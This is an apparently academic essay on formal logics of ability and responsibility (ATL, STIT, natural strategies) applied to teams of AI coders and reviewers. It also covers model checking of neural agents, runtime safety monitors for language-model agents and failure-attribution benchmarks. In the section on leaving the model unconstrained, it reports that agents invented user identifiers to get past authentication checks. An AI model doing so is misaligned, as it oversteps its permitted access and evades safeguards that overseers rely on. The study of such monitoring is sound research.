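No method is best for every problem, so it makes sense to run several at once and stop at the first conclusive answer. If none is conclusive, the investigator should record the question as unresolved. Concluding that H was unable to prevent the harm, when the tool merely failed to show that H could, would excuse people simply because their team was complicated.

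A company can also design its team so that exact checking is possible. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2018) proves that the problem is decidable, even with full memory, if every member of a designated group sees whatever information an outsider sends to any one of them. The result covers the abilities of that group and of any coalition inside it. If C's messages to one reviewer always reached the other as well, R and H could form such a group. The rule would also prevent a warning that both reviewers need from reaching only one of them.

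## What a trained policy could have done otherwise

The modeller gives every checker a list of the actions open to each agent. For H, the list is easy to defend, since a human reviewer who approved a change could ordinarily have blocked it. It is harder to defend for R, whose vote comes from a trained neural network and depends on the network's weights, its instructions, the change it receives and perhaps some random numbers. *Comparing Variants of Strategic Ability* concludes that what agents can achieve is much more sensitive to how one models them than researchers had generally realised, and a trained network adds new modelling choices.

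### Four readings of "R could have blocked it"

Suppose the risky change lets logged-out visitors read customer records. R has instructions to look for bugs, and it approves the change. An investigator later reruns R on the same input, and it blocks the change in 2 of 1,000 runs. With an added instruction to check who can read customer data, it blocks the change in 97 of 100 runs.

**The interface permits it.** On this reading, R could have blocked the change because the software that collects the votes accepts both "approve" and "block". The model of the coding team has used this reading so far. It is easy to check, but a one-line program that approves everything has the same interface, so it would also count as able to stop the harm.

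**R samples it with positive probability.** A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the system usually samples from these at random. Blocking the change in two of 1,000 runs is enough to count as being able to block it. But almost every output has at least a tiny probability, so this reading hardly differs from the previous one. If the operator sets the system to always pick the most likely output, R always approves this change and could not have blocked it. It seems wrong for one sampling setting to decide the verdict.

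A threshold on the probability of success works better. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of solving them. Success is practically impossible below a tiny bound and reliable above a higher one, while a success between the two may be a lucky guess. If "reliable" means at least half the time, R could not have blocked this change.

Schwarz's *An argument against conditional accounts of ability* uses a puzzle about trapped miners to show why luck is not enough for ability. Ten miners are in one of two shafts, you don't know which, and you can block only one shaft against the rising water. If you tried to save all ten, you would have to pick a shaft arbitrarily. You might pick the right one, but few people would say beforehand that you *can* save them.

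However, under this threshold R is responsible for occasional slips but not for flaws it nearly always misses, so a poor reviewer bears less responsibility than a good one. This is tolerable only if someone then asks who gave the poor reviewer the job.

**R would have blocked it under another prompt.** *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability *latent* if prompting or steering can bring it out, and *absent* if the model would need further training. R's ability to catch this flaw is latent. But R did not choose its instructions, so the alternative was available to whoever wrote them, not to R. When testing for a latent capability, the investigator has to count only prompts that someone could have written without knowing about the flaw, because almost any model would pass if told to "block this change."

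Changing the input can also help locate a failure. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures a model's success at a task normally, when given correct results from the earlier steps the task depends on, and when given corrupted ones. If R blocks the change when given an accurate summary of who can read the records, it can judge the risk but failed to work out who had access.

**R would have blocked it if trained differently.** The developer could have trained R on more flaws of this kind. This reading reveals little about R, because nearly any model could do nearly anything with enough training. It does point to the developer's choice of how to train R, made long before the vote.

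| Reading | Could R have blocked the change? | Who had the alternative? |
|---|---|---|
| the interface permits it | yes | R |
| positive probability | yes, unless the system always picks the most likely output | R, by luck |
| reliable on the same input | no | not R |
| another prompt | yes | the prompt writer |
| different training | yes | the developer |

If R could not have blocked this change, the verdicts on the rest of the team also change. Under Rule 1, where both reviewers must approve, H alone then decides whether the change ships, so H sees to the harm by approving it, which was not the case when R was free to block. Under Rule 2, where either approval is enough, R's approval makes the harm inevitable as soon as C writes the change, so C sees to the harm and neither reviewer does.

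### When a strategy exists but the agent cannot find it

The robber at the safe had a strategy that would have worked, but he didn't know the combination. Gladyshev and colleagues handle this case well by requiring agents to know *which* action prevents the outcome.

That requirement does not deal with every safe. Suppose a notice on the door gives two numbers of a hundred digits each, and adds that the code is the middle five digits of their product. The robber has one minute and no calculator. He has all the information he needs, and in standard logics of knowledge people know everything that follows from what they know, so he counts as knowing the code even though he cannot work it out in time.

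Similarly, R may read every line of a flawed change and still fail to distinguish it from a safe one, which is the most ordinary way for a reviewer to miss a flaw. It is better to base the model on R's behaviour in tests than to assume that R can tell two changes apart because their text differs. If R votes the same way on the flawed and corrected versions of a change, the modeller should treat them as situations that R cannot tell apart.

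### Natural strategies

*Natural Strategic Ability*, by Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, instead limits how complicated a strategy may be. A *natural strategy* is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent follows the first rule whose condition is true, and the last rule's condition always holds. The complexity of the strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions. The formula $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle^{\le k}\varphi$ means that coalition $A$ has a natural strategy of complexity at most $k$ that ensures $\varphi$.

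The main example is a ticket machine with eleven states. An ordinary ATL strategy is a table that gives the customer an action in every state. The natural strategy is a short list of rules: if you have paid, wait; if you have a ticket, wait; if there is an error, wait; if you have selected a ticket, pay; otherwise, select one. Each of the five conditions is a single symbol, so the complexity is 5, and no simpler strategy guarantees a ticket.

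For H, "if the change is risky, block it; otherwise approve it" has a complexity of only 2 if "risky" is a basic fact that H can observe directly. If H has to recognise risk from details of the code, the list might need thousands of conditions, and a bound of 50 would rightly exclude it. The bound suits H better than R, because a large network can follow rules far too complicated for a person. Jamroga and colleagues accept that unrestricted strategies may suit machines with extensive computing power, and aim their proposal at people and simple devices such as sensors.

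A bound can also make checking faster. If the bound is fixed, checking takes time polynomial in the size of the model, according to *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024), which introduced the first tool for this logic. *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, 2019) shows that limited knowledge usually makes the problem no harder, unlike in ordinary ATL. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues) extends the idea to systems that involve chance, such as reviewers with miss rates.

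The remedy is only partial, because a simple strategy can be impossible to find. "Type 23087" is a very simple strategy. Under the 2019 version, a strategy counts if it works from the actual state, so a robber facing that safe is able to open it even without knowing the combination. Jamroga and colleagues mention a stricter alternative that in effect requires *de re* knowledge. This gives the right answer for the unknown combination, but not for the notice with the two long numbers.

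Dima and Jamroga (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, also object that any fixed bound is arbitrary. If a recipe of 10 symbols is simple enough for buying a coffee, there is no clear reason to reject one of 11. They instead define an agent as having an ability if a single program, running within a chosen limit on computing time, wins every game in a family of games. Writing the code for one door into such a program would not be enough, because the program has to work out the code for every door.

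This is much closer to being able to *find* a strategy, but no algorithm can check it in general, even for severely restricted inputs. The limits are also coarse. The usual one is polynomial time, which allows long multiplication, so the robber would count as able to open every such door if given more than a minute. The idea is still useful for R. "Block" is always the right vote on a risky change, so the fact that R could have cast it on one occasion establishes very little. It is better to ask whether R's procedure catches risky changes across a large family of cases, which testers can answer approximately.

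### Language models that propose strategies

Searching for natural strategies is slow because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the bound. Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, use the open-weight language model Qwen3-32B to generate candidates. The model is given a description of the team and the goal, and it proposes a list of rules for each member of the coalition. The VITAMIN checker tests the proposal. If the proposal fails but the goal is possible in ordinary ATL, the model receives the checker's diagnosis and tries again.

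They built a set of 4,211 problems and report results for 1,411 of them. The model proposed a strategy that did not work in 41 cases and found none in 72 cases where ordinary ATL allowed one, for an accuracy of 92%. Some of those 72 may not be real failures, because ordinary ATL ignores the bound on complexity. The method took about 200 seconds on a problem with 50 states, a coalition of 11 agents and a bound of 100. An earlier exhaustive search tool ran out of time at 14 states, though it was much faster on the smallest problems.

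A strategy that passes the check is certain to work in the model, so an investigator could present it as a short list of what a coalition should have done. The method makes it easier to establish that a simple strategy existed, but a failed search does not show that there was none. Finding a strategy also does not show that R or H could have found it, because Qwen3-32B had a complete description of every state and transition.

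### Two copies of one model

Suppose the company replaces H with a copy of R, and each copy misses 20% of risky changes. Under Rule 1, a risky change ships only if both copies miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$. But if they have the same weights, instructions and input, and always pick the most likely output, they miss the same changes, so the joint miss rate is 20%, the same as for one reviewer.

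In between, the joint rate is $0.04 + 0.16\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two copies' errors.

| Risk that a risky change ships | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 (both must approve) | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Rule 2 (either approval suffices) | 36% | 28% | 20% |

With identical errors, the choice of rule makes no difference, because the rules differ only when the votes are split.

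Identical copies also break STIT's independence condition, which requires every combination of choices to be possible. If the copies can never vote differently, one copy's approval leaves open only the history in which both approve. Under Rule 1, each copy therefore sees to the harm alone and could alone have guaranteed its prevention, as though it controlled the other's vote. But neither copy affects the other, and they agree only because they share weights and an input.

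A concurrent game structure has the opposite problem, because it includes split votes that never occur. The simplest solution is to model identical copies as one agent that casts two votes. If we allow that agent to block, it could have guaranteed prevention alone under either rule. Under Rule 2, the minimal group then shrinks from two reviewers to one agent, which matches the number of separate judgments the company was relying on.

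Random sampling restores the independence condition but does not make the copies' errors statistically independent. Suppose a quarter of risky changes are hard, and each copy misses 80% of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Any pair of votes on a hard change is possible, so the independence condition holds. Each copy misses 20% of risky changes overall, but both miss the same change 16% of the time, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Only testing both copies on the same changes would reveal this.

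### Developers, deployers and prompt writers

If R's alternatives lay in its training and prompt, the formal model should include the people who chose both. Suppose the developer could have trained R on flaws of this kind and the prompt writer could have told it to check who can read customer data, but neither did. The table lists the minimal groups that could, from the start, have guaranteed prevention, with H included again as the other reviewer.

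| How the modeller treats R | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| an agent that can vote either way | C; R; H | C; R and H |
| part of the environment; better training or a better prompt makes it block | C; H; developer; prompt writer | C; developer and H; prompt writer and H |
| part of the environment; it blocks only with both | C; H; developer and prompt writer | C; developer, prompt writer and H |

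In the top row, adding the developer and prompt writer changes nothing, because neither can guarantee a block while R is free to approve the change whatever its training and prompt. They can guarantee one only if the modeller limits what R can do. A compromise is to keep R as an agent but let earlier choices remove some of its options, so that after better training R's only option is to block this change. Under Rule 1, C, R, H, the developer and the prompt writer could then each have prevented the harm alone.

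The deployer, the company that deploys R, can also be an agent. Suppose it chose Rule 2 but could have chosen Rule 1, and that either better training or a better prompt would have been enough. The deployer and H then form a minimal group, since the deployer could have required both approvals and H could have blocked the change. The deployer also forms a minimal group with the developer, and another with the prompt writer.

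All three of these groups disappear if the modeller adds the option of not using a coding agent, because the deployer could then have prevented the harm alone. That is true but not very informative, like saying that a driver could have avoided a crash by not driving. An investigator who wants to improve the process should probably leave this option out and state that they have done so.

These results also assume that training and prompts have guaranteed effects, but in practice they only change how often R misses flaws. Limits on risk are therefore more realistic than guarantees. Requiring knowledge shortens the list further by excluding a developer who had no idea that R missed such flaws. A developer who had seen test results showing that extra training would fix the problem might still qualify.

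### Is the model an agent at all?

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives perhaps the best argument for counting some AI systems as agents. He asks whether the best way to explain a system's behaviour is to treat it as having goals, alternatives and control over its actions. When we explain a choice by a goal, we assume that the system had several options, evaluated them and picked one, as economists assume of consumers. So if the best explanation of R's votes is that R aims to catch bugs and believes this change has none, we already assume that R had the option of blocking it.

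The obvious objection is that a network with fixed weights and no random sampling can produce only one output for a given input. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. The description "a reviewer that aims to catch bugs and has read this change" fits many internal states, and some of them may lead to a block, even though R's exact internal state allows only approval. *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, a reply to his wider theory of free will, argues that physical facts can still limit what an agent can do. This objection seems stronger for R than for a person, because an investigator with a saved copy of R can run it again and watch it approve the change every time, while nobody can put a human reviewer back into exactly the same state.

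*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* criticises List's account for leaving out consciousness and warns that people may use algorithms to evade responsibility. Consciousness matters if the verdict is meant to justify resentment or punishment, but the logics here describe only who could have done what. The worry about evasion applies to them directly, as the table of minimal groups shows.

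It is also hard to say whether a system could have done something that its preferences rule out. Dastani and Yazdanpanah imagine a car whose manufacturer designed it to put its passengers' safety first, so that it will not hit a roadblock even to spare a pedestrian. They ask whether hitting the roadblock was an alternative for the car. List's view of Martin Luther suggests that it was. List thinks that Luther, who supposedly said he could do no other, had a choice and rejected one option because of his values. This seems right, since otherwise any system that always does what it prefers would have an excuse for everything. But the manufacturer chose the car's preferences, so the model should include the manufacturer too.

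The best argument for treating R as part of the environment is that "block" may be an option R has in the formal model but could never have taken. People chose R's weights, instructions and sampling settings, which determine its vote together with the input and any random numbers. If R would always have approved this change, counting it as an agent with a veto credits the team with a safeguard it never had. It also hides the fact that people had the power to provide one.

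But there is a practical reason to treat R as free to do anything. To make R part of the environment, a modeller has to specify how it will vote on every change it might receive, which nobody fully knows. If H can prevent a harm whatever R does, H's power does not depend on a guess about R.

The modeller can take account of both arguments by choosing the assumption to suit the question. R should be free to vote either way when the question is whether H could have prevented the harm. When the question is whether R could have prevented it, the modeller should allow only the votes that R reliably produces on such an input. Both choices make it harder to conclude that someone had the power to prevent the harm, which makes that conclusion more trustworthy when it does follow. Neither assumption is enough to settle whether the developer or the prompt writer could have prevented the harm. For that,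 the investigator needs evidence of how R votes after other training or with other prompts.

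## Building and checking models of neural agents

To use such evidence, a model checker needs a model of the running system. A modeller can encode a trained network's arithmetic, write or learn a simpler process that behaves like the agent, or assume the agent can output anything and model only the workflow around it. Each method can bias conclusions about who could have prevented a harm.

### Encoding the network itself

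In many networks, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit therefore follows one of two linear equations, and a yes-or-no variable can record which. These equations and variables turn the whole network into a *mixed-integer linear program*, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Ordinary optimisation software can then check whether any input leads to a given output.

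*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva et al., 2020) presents the first tool for checking the strategic abilities of agents with neural components, which uses this encoding. The agents perceive with neural networks and choose actions by ordinary rules. In the main example, two aircraft are dangerously close in altitude, and each has a collision-avoidance system with nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has four inputs, seven hidden layers of 45 units and nine outputs. Every second, the system issues an advisory and the pilot chooses an acceleration that complies with it. The formula $\langle\langle \text{own}\rangle\rangle X^k\,\text{safe}$ means that one pilot can ensure that the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically after $k$ seconds, whatever the other pilot does.

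The tool searches for a starting position from which this is false. It covers a continuous band of altitudes at once, but the program has to represent a separate future for every sequence of choices the pilot could make. With two accelerations to choose from each second, there are 1,024 futures after ten seconds. The method also needs a limit on the number of steps, because the problem is undecidable without one.

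In this model the pilots are the agents, and the trained networks are fixed parts of their environment. A positive result means a pilot could have kept the aircraft apart with the networks as they were. However, strategies need not be uniform, so the pilot's strategy may depend on facts she could not see. Pilots in the model also cannot ignore the advisories, so a negative result means only that no obedient pilot could have guaranteed safety. To find out whether a pilot could have done better by disobeying, an investigator would have to add that option to the model.

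*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) extends the approach to teams of any size by reducing them to a limited number of agents.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, check agents whose networks carry a memory from one step to the next. In one test, a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units steers a simulated moon lander through unpredictable wind. They check whether the lander's tilt is sure to be within a given limit after a set number of steps. The table compares their method's running times, in seconds, with those of two earlier methods for three tilt limits.

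| Steps | RNSVerify (2019) | Exact encoding (2023) | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | 0.1 or less |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

The new method is much faster, but going from five steps to ten still multiplies its running time by about eight to eleven. In a second test, with two or four agents that each have two layers of eight units, the running time grows almost exponentially over nine steps. Claims with no time limit are undecidable in general, but some can be proved. For example, Hosseini and colleagues proved that one network with two layers of 16 units will keep a pole balanced on a moving cart forever.

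Much of the speed comes from trying a rough method first. *Bound propagation* calculates the range of values that each unit can take, then uses those ranges to calculate the next ones. This can make the ranges too wide. In an example from the article, two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and the output starts at zero and changes at each step by

$$z_t = \max\bigl(0,\; z_{t-1} + \max(0, x_2 - x_1) - (x_1 + x_2)\bigr)$$

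The output is always zero, because the amount subtracted is always at least as large as the amount added. But bound propagation treats the two amounts as unrelated, so it includes the case of adding 1 and subtracting 0 at every step. After three steps it can show only that the output is between 0 and 3. It therefore returns "unknown" when checking whether the output is at most 2, and the slower exact method is needed.

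Hosseini and colleagues use linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes what happens on every run and has no coalition operators. Two of the three tests of responsibility still reduce to checking whether harm always follows, much as Parker and colleagues reduce them to searches for a plan. To test seeing-to-it, the modeller first fixes the coalition's actual behaviour. To test prevention with others fixed, the modeller fixes everyone else's actual behaviour and assumes that chance plays no part. The third test, guaranteed prevention, requires searching for a strategy, which a single LTL check cannot do.

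C and R are far too large for any of these experiments. A language model with 32 billion parameters is more than two million times as large as one of the collision-avoidance networks, so anyone modelling such a team needs something simpler.

### Using a decision process

A *Markov decision process* describes a single decision-maker. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for entering each state. Most research on reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, uses this model.

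*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) translates such a process into a STIT model by unrolling it into a tree. The starting state becomes the first moment, each action there becomes one of the agent's choices, and each possible next state becomes a later moment. The same steps then apply to each later moment. A state that the process revisits gets a new moment for each visit. The paper also adds action types, so that blocking a change on Monday and blocking one on Tuesday are different choices of the same type.

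Suppose R reviews a risky change under Rule 1, where both reviewers must approve, and the process records that H approves half of such changes. In the STIT model, R's approval leaves open some histories with harm and some without, while a block leaves only harmless ones. So if R approves and harm follows, the model correctly implies that R could have prevented the harm but did not see to it. But H's decision becomes a chance event, because Makarova and Abbas treat all other agents as part of chance and the environment. The model therefore cannot represent H's power to prevent the harm, or the fact that R and H saw to it together.

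Concurrent stochastic games avoid this by giving every agent its own choices while still allowing for chance. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the checker PRISM-games analyses these games. It also discusses extending the method to systems with neural components, such as a self-driving car that uses a neural network to classify images.

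Makarova and Abbas use their translation to define duties. An agent ought to see to it that $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ holds whenever the agent follows the policy with the highest expected reward. A checker can test this on the original process without building the tree. However, Makarova and Abbas never write down the reward that defines the duty, which is separate from the one that defines the agent's task. They suspect that some duties can't be defined by any reward attached to individual states.

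Makarova and Abbas also give an algorithm for training an agent under a requirement, such as reaching a goal with a probability of at least 40%. It starts with a policy that meets the requirement, then changes the action in one state at a time to earn more reward. On examples with four and six states, it took less than 0.2 seconds. They state that every policy it produces meets the requirement, but this seems to be wrong, because the algorithm applies the minimum probability to each state separately. Suppose the minimum is 50%, and the agent has a 50% chance of reaching a state where success is certain and otherwise fails. In that state, the algorithm may switch to an action that has a higher reward but succeeds only half the time, because 50% is enough there. The overall chance of success then falls to 25%.

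In these examples someone wrote the process down, but software can also learn one from an agent's behaviour. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews two systems that do this. ProbGuard uses records of past runs to learn a *Markov chain*, which has states and probabilities but no actions. It uses the chain to warn of likely violations, and in one test it reduced household agents' unsafe behaviour by 65%. AgentGuard learns a Markov decision process while the agent is running.

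A decision process is better than a Markov chain for analysing responsibility. A Markov chain can record how often R approves risky changes, but it doesn't represent the agents' alternative actions, so it can predict a harm without showing who could have stopped it. However, a decision process learned from a log has no data on actions nobody tried. If R has never blocked a change to the login system, the modeller has to guess what would have happened next. C might have fixed the flaw, or it might have split the change into smaller pieces and submitted it again.

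### Leaving the language model unconstrained

A modeller can avoid predicting a language model's behaviour by assuming that the model may output anything. AgentVerify, a system surveyed by Dantas and colleagues, places the language model inside a small state machine as a component with unpredictable output. It checks the rules around that component, such as those for how the agent uses tools and when a human must step in.

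For the coding team under Rule 1, a checker could let C write any change and R cast either vote, and still prove that nothing ships without H's approval. The proof would still hold if the company replaced either model with a new version.

AgentProof extracts a workflow graph from software built with any of four common agent frameworks. It takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a check on human approval. These mistakes were in the workflow around the language model, so a better model would not have fixed them. But the method works only when the workflow is fixed in advance, and many agents plan as they go.

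"Anything" also covers only the outputs the modeller thought of. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment on two open-weight models in which safety software intercepted up to 94% of agents' unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. One reason was that agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. A formal model in which agents can enter only genuine identifiers would not include this behaviour.

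A company can instead make the modeller's assumptions true by enforcing them. In Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, software checks each message between negotiating agents against the negotiation's rules before delivering it. If such a filter stops every message that breaks the rules, the modeller can leave those messages out of the model.

Leaving out behaviour merely because it would be irrational is riskier. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which honest bidding is the best strategy. One language model bid its true valuation in every trial, and the other did so in about 3% of trials.

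### Why one model is not enough

Because $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\Box\neg\text{harm}$ requires *some* strategy of $A$ to work against *everything* the others might do, mistakes about the two sides have opposite effects.

If the model gives outsiders behaviours they don't really have, the coalition has to guard against things that could never happen, so the claim "the coalition could have prevented the harm" is true in the model too rarely. If the model gives the coalition actions it doesn't really have, one of those actions may prevent the harm, and the claim is true too often. A model that makes both mistakes could be wrong in either direction.

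The remedy is to check two models, which serve as lower and upper bounds like those used for limited knowledge:

- The *cautious* model gives the coalition only the actions it definitely has, and gives outsiders everything they might do. If the coalition can prevent the harm here, it really can.
- The *generous* model gives the coalition every action it might have, and gives outsiders only what they definitely can do. If the coalition cannot prevent the harm here, it really cannot.

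Otherwise, the question remains open.

Suppose that, before launch, testers give R 40 changes with the same kind of flaw, and R votes the same way on all of them. We then treat that vote as one R definitely can cast, and the other as one it might cast. H can definitely cast either vote. The table shows who can guarantee that such a change never ships under Rule 2, where one approval is enough to ship it.

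| R's votes in the tests | Coalition | Cautious model | Generous model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blocked all 40 | H alone | no | yes | open |
| blocked all 40 | R and H | yes | yes | they can |
| approved all 40 | H alone | no | no | H cannot |
| approved all 40 | R and H | no | yes | open |

A single model in which R can always vote either way would give definite answers to both open questions, and either answer could be wrong. In the top row, the answer for H alone would be "no", but H can prevent the harm if R in fact blocks every such change. In the bottom row, the answer for the pair would be "yes", but they cannot prevent the harm if R in fact approves every such change.

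To establish that a coalition is a *minimal group*, an investigator must show that the coalition can prevent the harm in the cautious model and that no smaller coalition inside it can do so in the generous model. In the case where R blocked all 40 changes, R and H can prevent the harm together, but H may be able to do so alone, so the pair may not be a minimal group.

The same care applies when a modeller merges similar states to make a model smaller. In the cautious model, the coalition should have an action in a merged state only if it has that action in all the original states, while outsiders should have every action they have in at least one of them.

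Approximating a network creates the same problem. Bound propagation includes outputs that the network can never produce. It can still prove that something bad never happens, but it can't reliably prove that some run exists, because that run may depend on an impossible output. Hosseini and colleagues therefore use only their exact method when they search for a run that never reaches its goal. If R belongs to the coalition, bound propagation could include votes that R would never cast.

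### What researchers have checked so far

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases for work from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents, and included 38 studies. Temporal logic was the most common formal basis, used in 13 of them. Only one study, ProbGuard, used probabilistic methods, although language models usually choose their output partly at random. The systems that checked whole plans handled about 5 to 30 actions, whereas a long software task can involve hundreds.

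Only two of the studies verified multi-agent systems, and neither used ATL. One used LTL on a single combined automaton to check how a language model assigned tasks to several robots. The other, AgentVerify, used CTL, a restricted form of CTL\*. Both logics can be used to prove that two robots never collide, but neither has an operator for expressing which robot could have prevented a possible collision.

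The survey probably understates the amount of work in the area. When the team repeated the search in September 2026, they found 11 relevant papers that were not among the 38. They also name two later tools that could help with multi-agent systems. ATL\*AS checks coalitions' abilities, and Sajjad Khan's tool detects concurrency errors among language-model agents, such as two agents overwriting each other's work. Khan verified the tool with TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems, and Verus, which proves programs correct.

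Dantas and colleagues consider the main bottleneck to be specification, or turning a requirement into a correct formula. In one benchmark, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. About 96% of its translations were grammatical, but only 25% had the right meaning. If a formula is wrong, a checker may find no violation in an unsafe system.

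### From plain language to ATL

Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, built a translator that turns claims about what coalitions can do into logical formulas. Two experts wrote 1,100 sentences, each paired with its formula in ATL or ATL\*, and the team kept 218 of these pairs for testing. The table shows the share of test sentences that two of the language models translated correctly.

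| Model | No examples in the prompt | A few examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 30% | 46% |
| the same Qwen model after training on the task | 84% | 84% |

The difference between the two best results is well within sampling error. A company can therefore use a small trained model on its own computers to translate confidential requirements, with little or no loss of accuracy.

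The scores depend on another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, which judged whether translations that didn't exactly match the expert's formula still had the right meaning. Aruta and colleagues chose it because it agreed most closely with human experts, on about 82% of a sample that deliberately included many disputed cases. GPT-5.4 was much stricter and gave its own best set of translations only 63%, mostly because it rejected harmless changes in the names of facts.

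Some sentences need two formulas because they are ambiguous. "Every reviewer can guarantee that no harm occurs" could mean that each reviewer can do so alone or that they can do so together:

$$\langle\langle R\rangle\rangle\Box\neg\text{harm} \wedge \langle\langle H\rangle\rangle\Box\neg\text{harm} \qquad\qquad \langle\langle R,H\rangle\rangle\Box\neg\text{harm}$$

When a risky change awaits review, both formulas are true under Rule 1, but only the second is true under Rule 2. A company that meant the first formula but checked the second would wrongly conclude that Rule 2 gave each reviewer a veto. Aruta and colleagues count a translation of an ambiguous sentence as correct only if it includes both readings, so that the user can choose between them.

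The translator is built into the model checker VITAMIN, which rejects ungrammatical formulas but cannot detect a grammatical formula with the wrong meaning. At 84% accuracy, the chance that ten requirements are all translated correctly is about 18% if errors are independent. Before relying on a translated formula, a company should therefore test it on a few small cases where people already agree on the answer, such as the two approval rules.

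## Finding the responsible agent in logs of language-model teams

Engineers who debug a team of language models usually work from a log of a failed run rather than a formal model of the team, and they want to know which agent to fix. *Failure attribution* is the task of naming the agent and the step at fault from such a log. Researchers have mostly studied whether a language model can do this automatically, largely without using the logics of agency. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* and conclude that researchers have not agreed on what the task is supposed to find.

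### Benchmarks and scores

The starting point is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. In each run, experts labelled one agent and one step as responsible for the failure. CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task, produced 126 of the runs, and Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists, produced the other 58. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), the CaptainAgent logs have at most ten turns, while the Magentic-One logs average 52 and reach 130.

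In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace information backwards from the wrong answer to find where errors entered. They then ask a language model which correction would have led to the right answer.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs that records what each agent read as well as what it wrote. The paper's best methods let a language model search the log and, in one version, replay part of the run.

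Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a small model on TracerTraj, a larger collection with automatically generated labels.

| Data | Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 58 longer logs | random guess | 12% | 4% |
| Who&When, 58 longer logs | model reads the whole log at once | 48% | 5% |
| Who&When, 58 longer logs | tracing errors backwards | 74% | 33% |
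| Who&When, 126 shorter logs | random guess | 29% | 19% |
| Who&When, 126 shorter logs | model reads the whole log at once | 60% | 16% |
| Who&When, 126 shorter logs | tracing errors backwards | 67% | 50% |
| TraceElephant, 220 logs | model searches the log | 66% | 30% |
| TraceElephant, 220 logs | model searches the log and replays | 67% | 33% |
| TracerTraj, 790 test logs | small trained model | 81% | 63% |
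| Who&When, all 184 logs | the same model, no further training | 46% | 20% |

Finding the step is much harder than finding the agent. On the shorter logs, a model that reads the whole log at once finds the right step less often than a random guess would. There are also too few logs for small differences between methods to mean much. On the 58 longer ones, the method of Liao and colleagues finds the right step in two more logs than the previous best method.

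The rows are not fully comparable. The TraceElephant scores are for methods that are given the correct answer to the task. Without it, the search method's accuracy falls to 59% for agents and 26% for steps. Most of the results in the table also come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found the right step in 22% of the Who&When logs, and in 43% when Jiang and colleagues added their small model's predictions to its prompt.

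Accuracy also depends on what the log contains. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. They estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures are ones developers could not reliably attribute from the outputs alone.

### Two definitions of the step at fault

Suppose one agent makes up a fact, and two steps later a verifier whose job is to catch such errors misses it. Chen and colleagues hold the verifier responsible, because the team could still have recovered until that point. Under the Who&When definition, the agent that made up the fact is responsible if correcting that fact would have made the run succeed.

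Chen and colleagues look for the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. In ATL, with $q_t$ for the state after step $t$ and $Ag$ for the whole team, this is

$$t^* = \min\{t : q_t \models \neg\langle\langle Ag\rangle\rangle\Diamond\,\text{success}\}$$

The decisive error in a failed run is the first step after which even the whole team $Ag$, acting together, has no way to succeed. The agent at fault is the one that acted at that step. If tools can behave randomly, $Ag$ has to include them, so that lucky results count as ways to succeed.

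Who&When uses the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have reversed the failure. Let $\tilde\tau^{(i)}$ be the run that follows if someone corrects step $i$ and the later agents react as they normally would, and let $Z$ be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Then

$$i^* = \min\{i : Z(\tilde\tau^{(i)}) = 0\}$$

This is a but-for test that holds the other agents' strategies fixed, plus a rule that the earliest step wins a tie.

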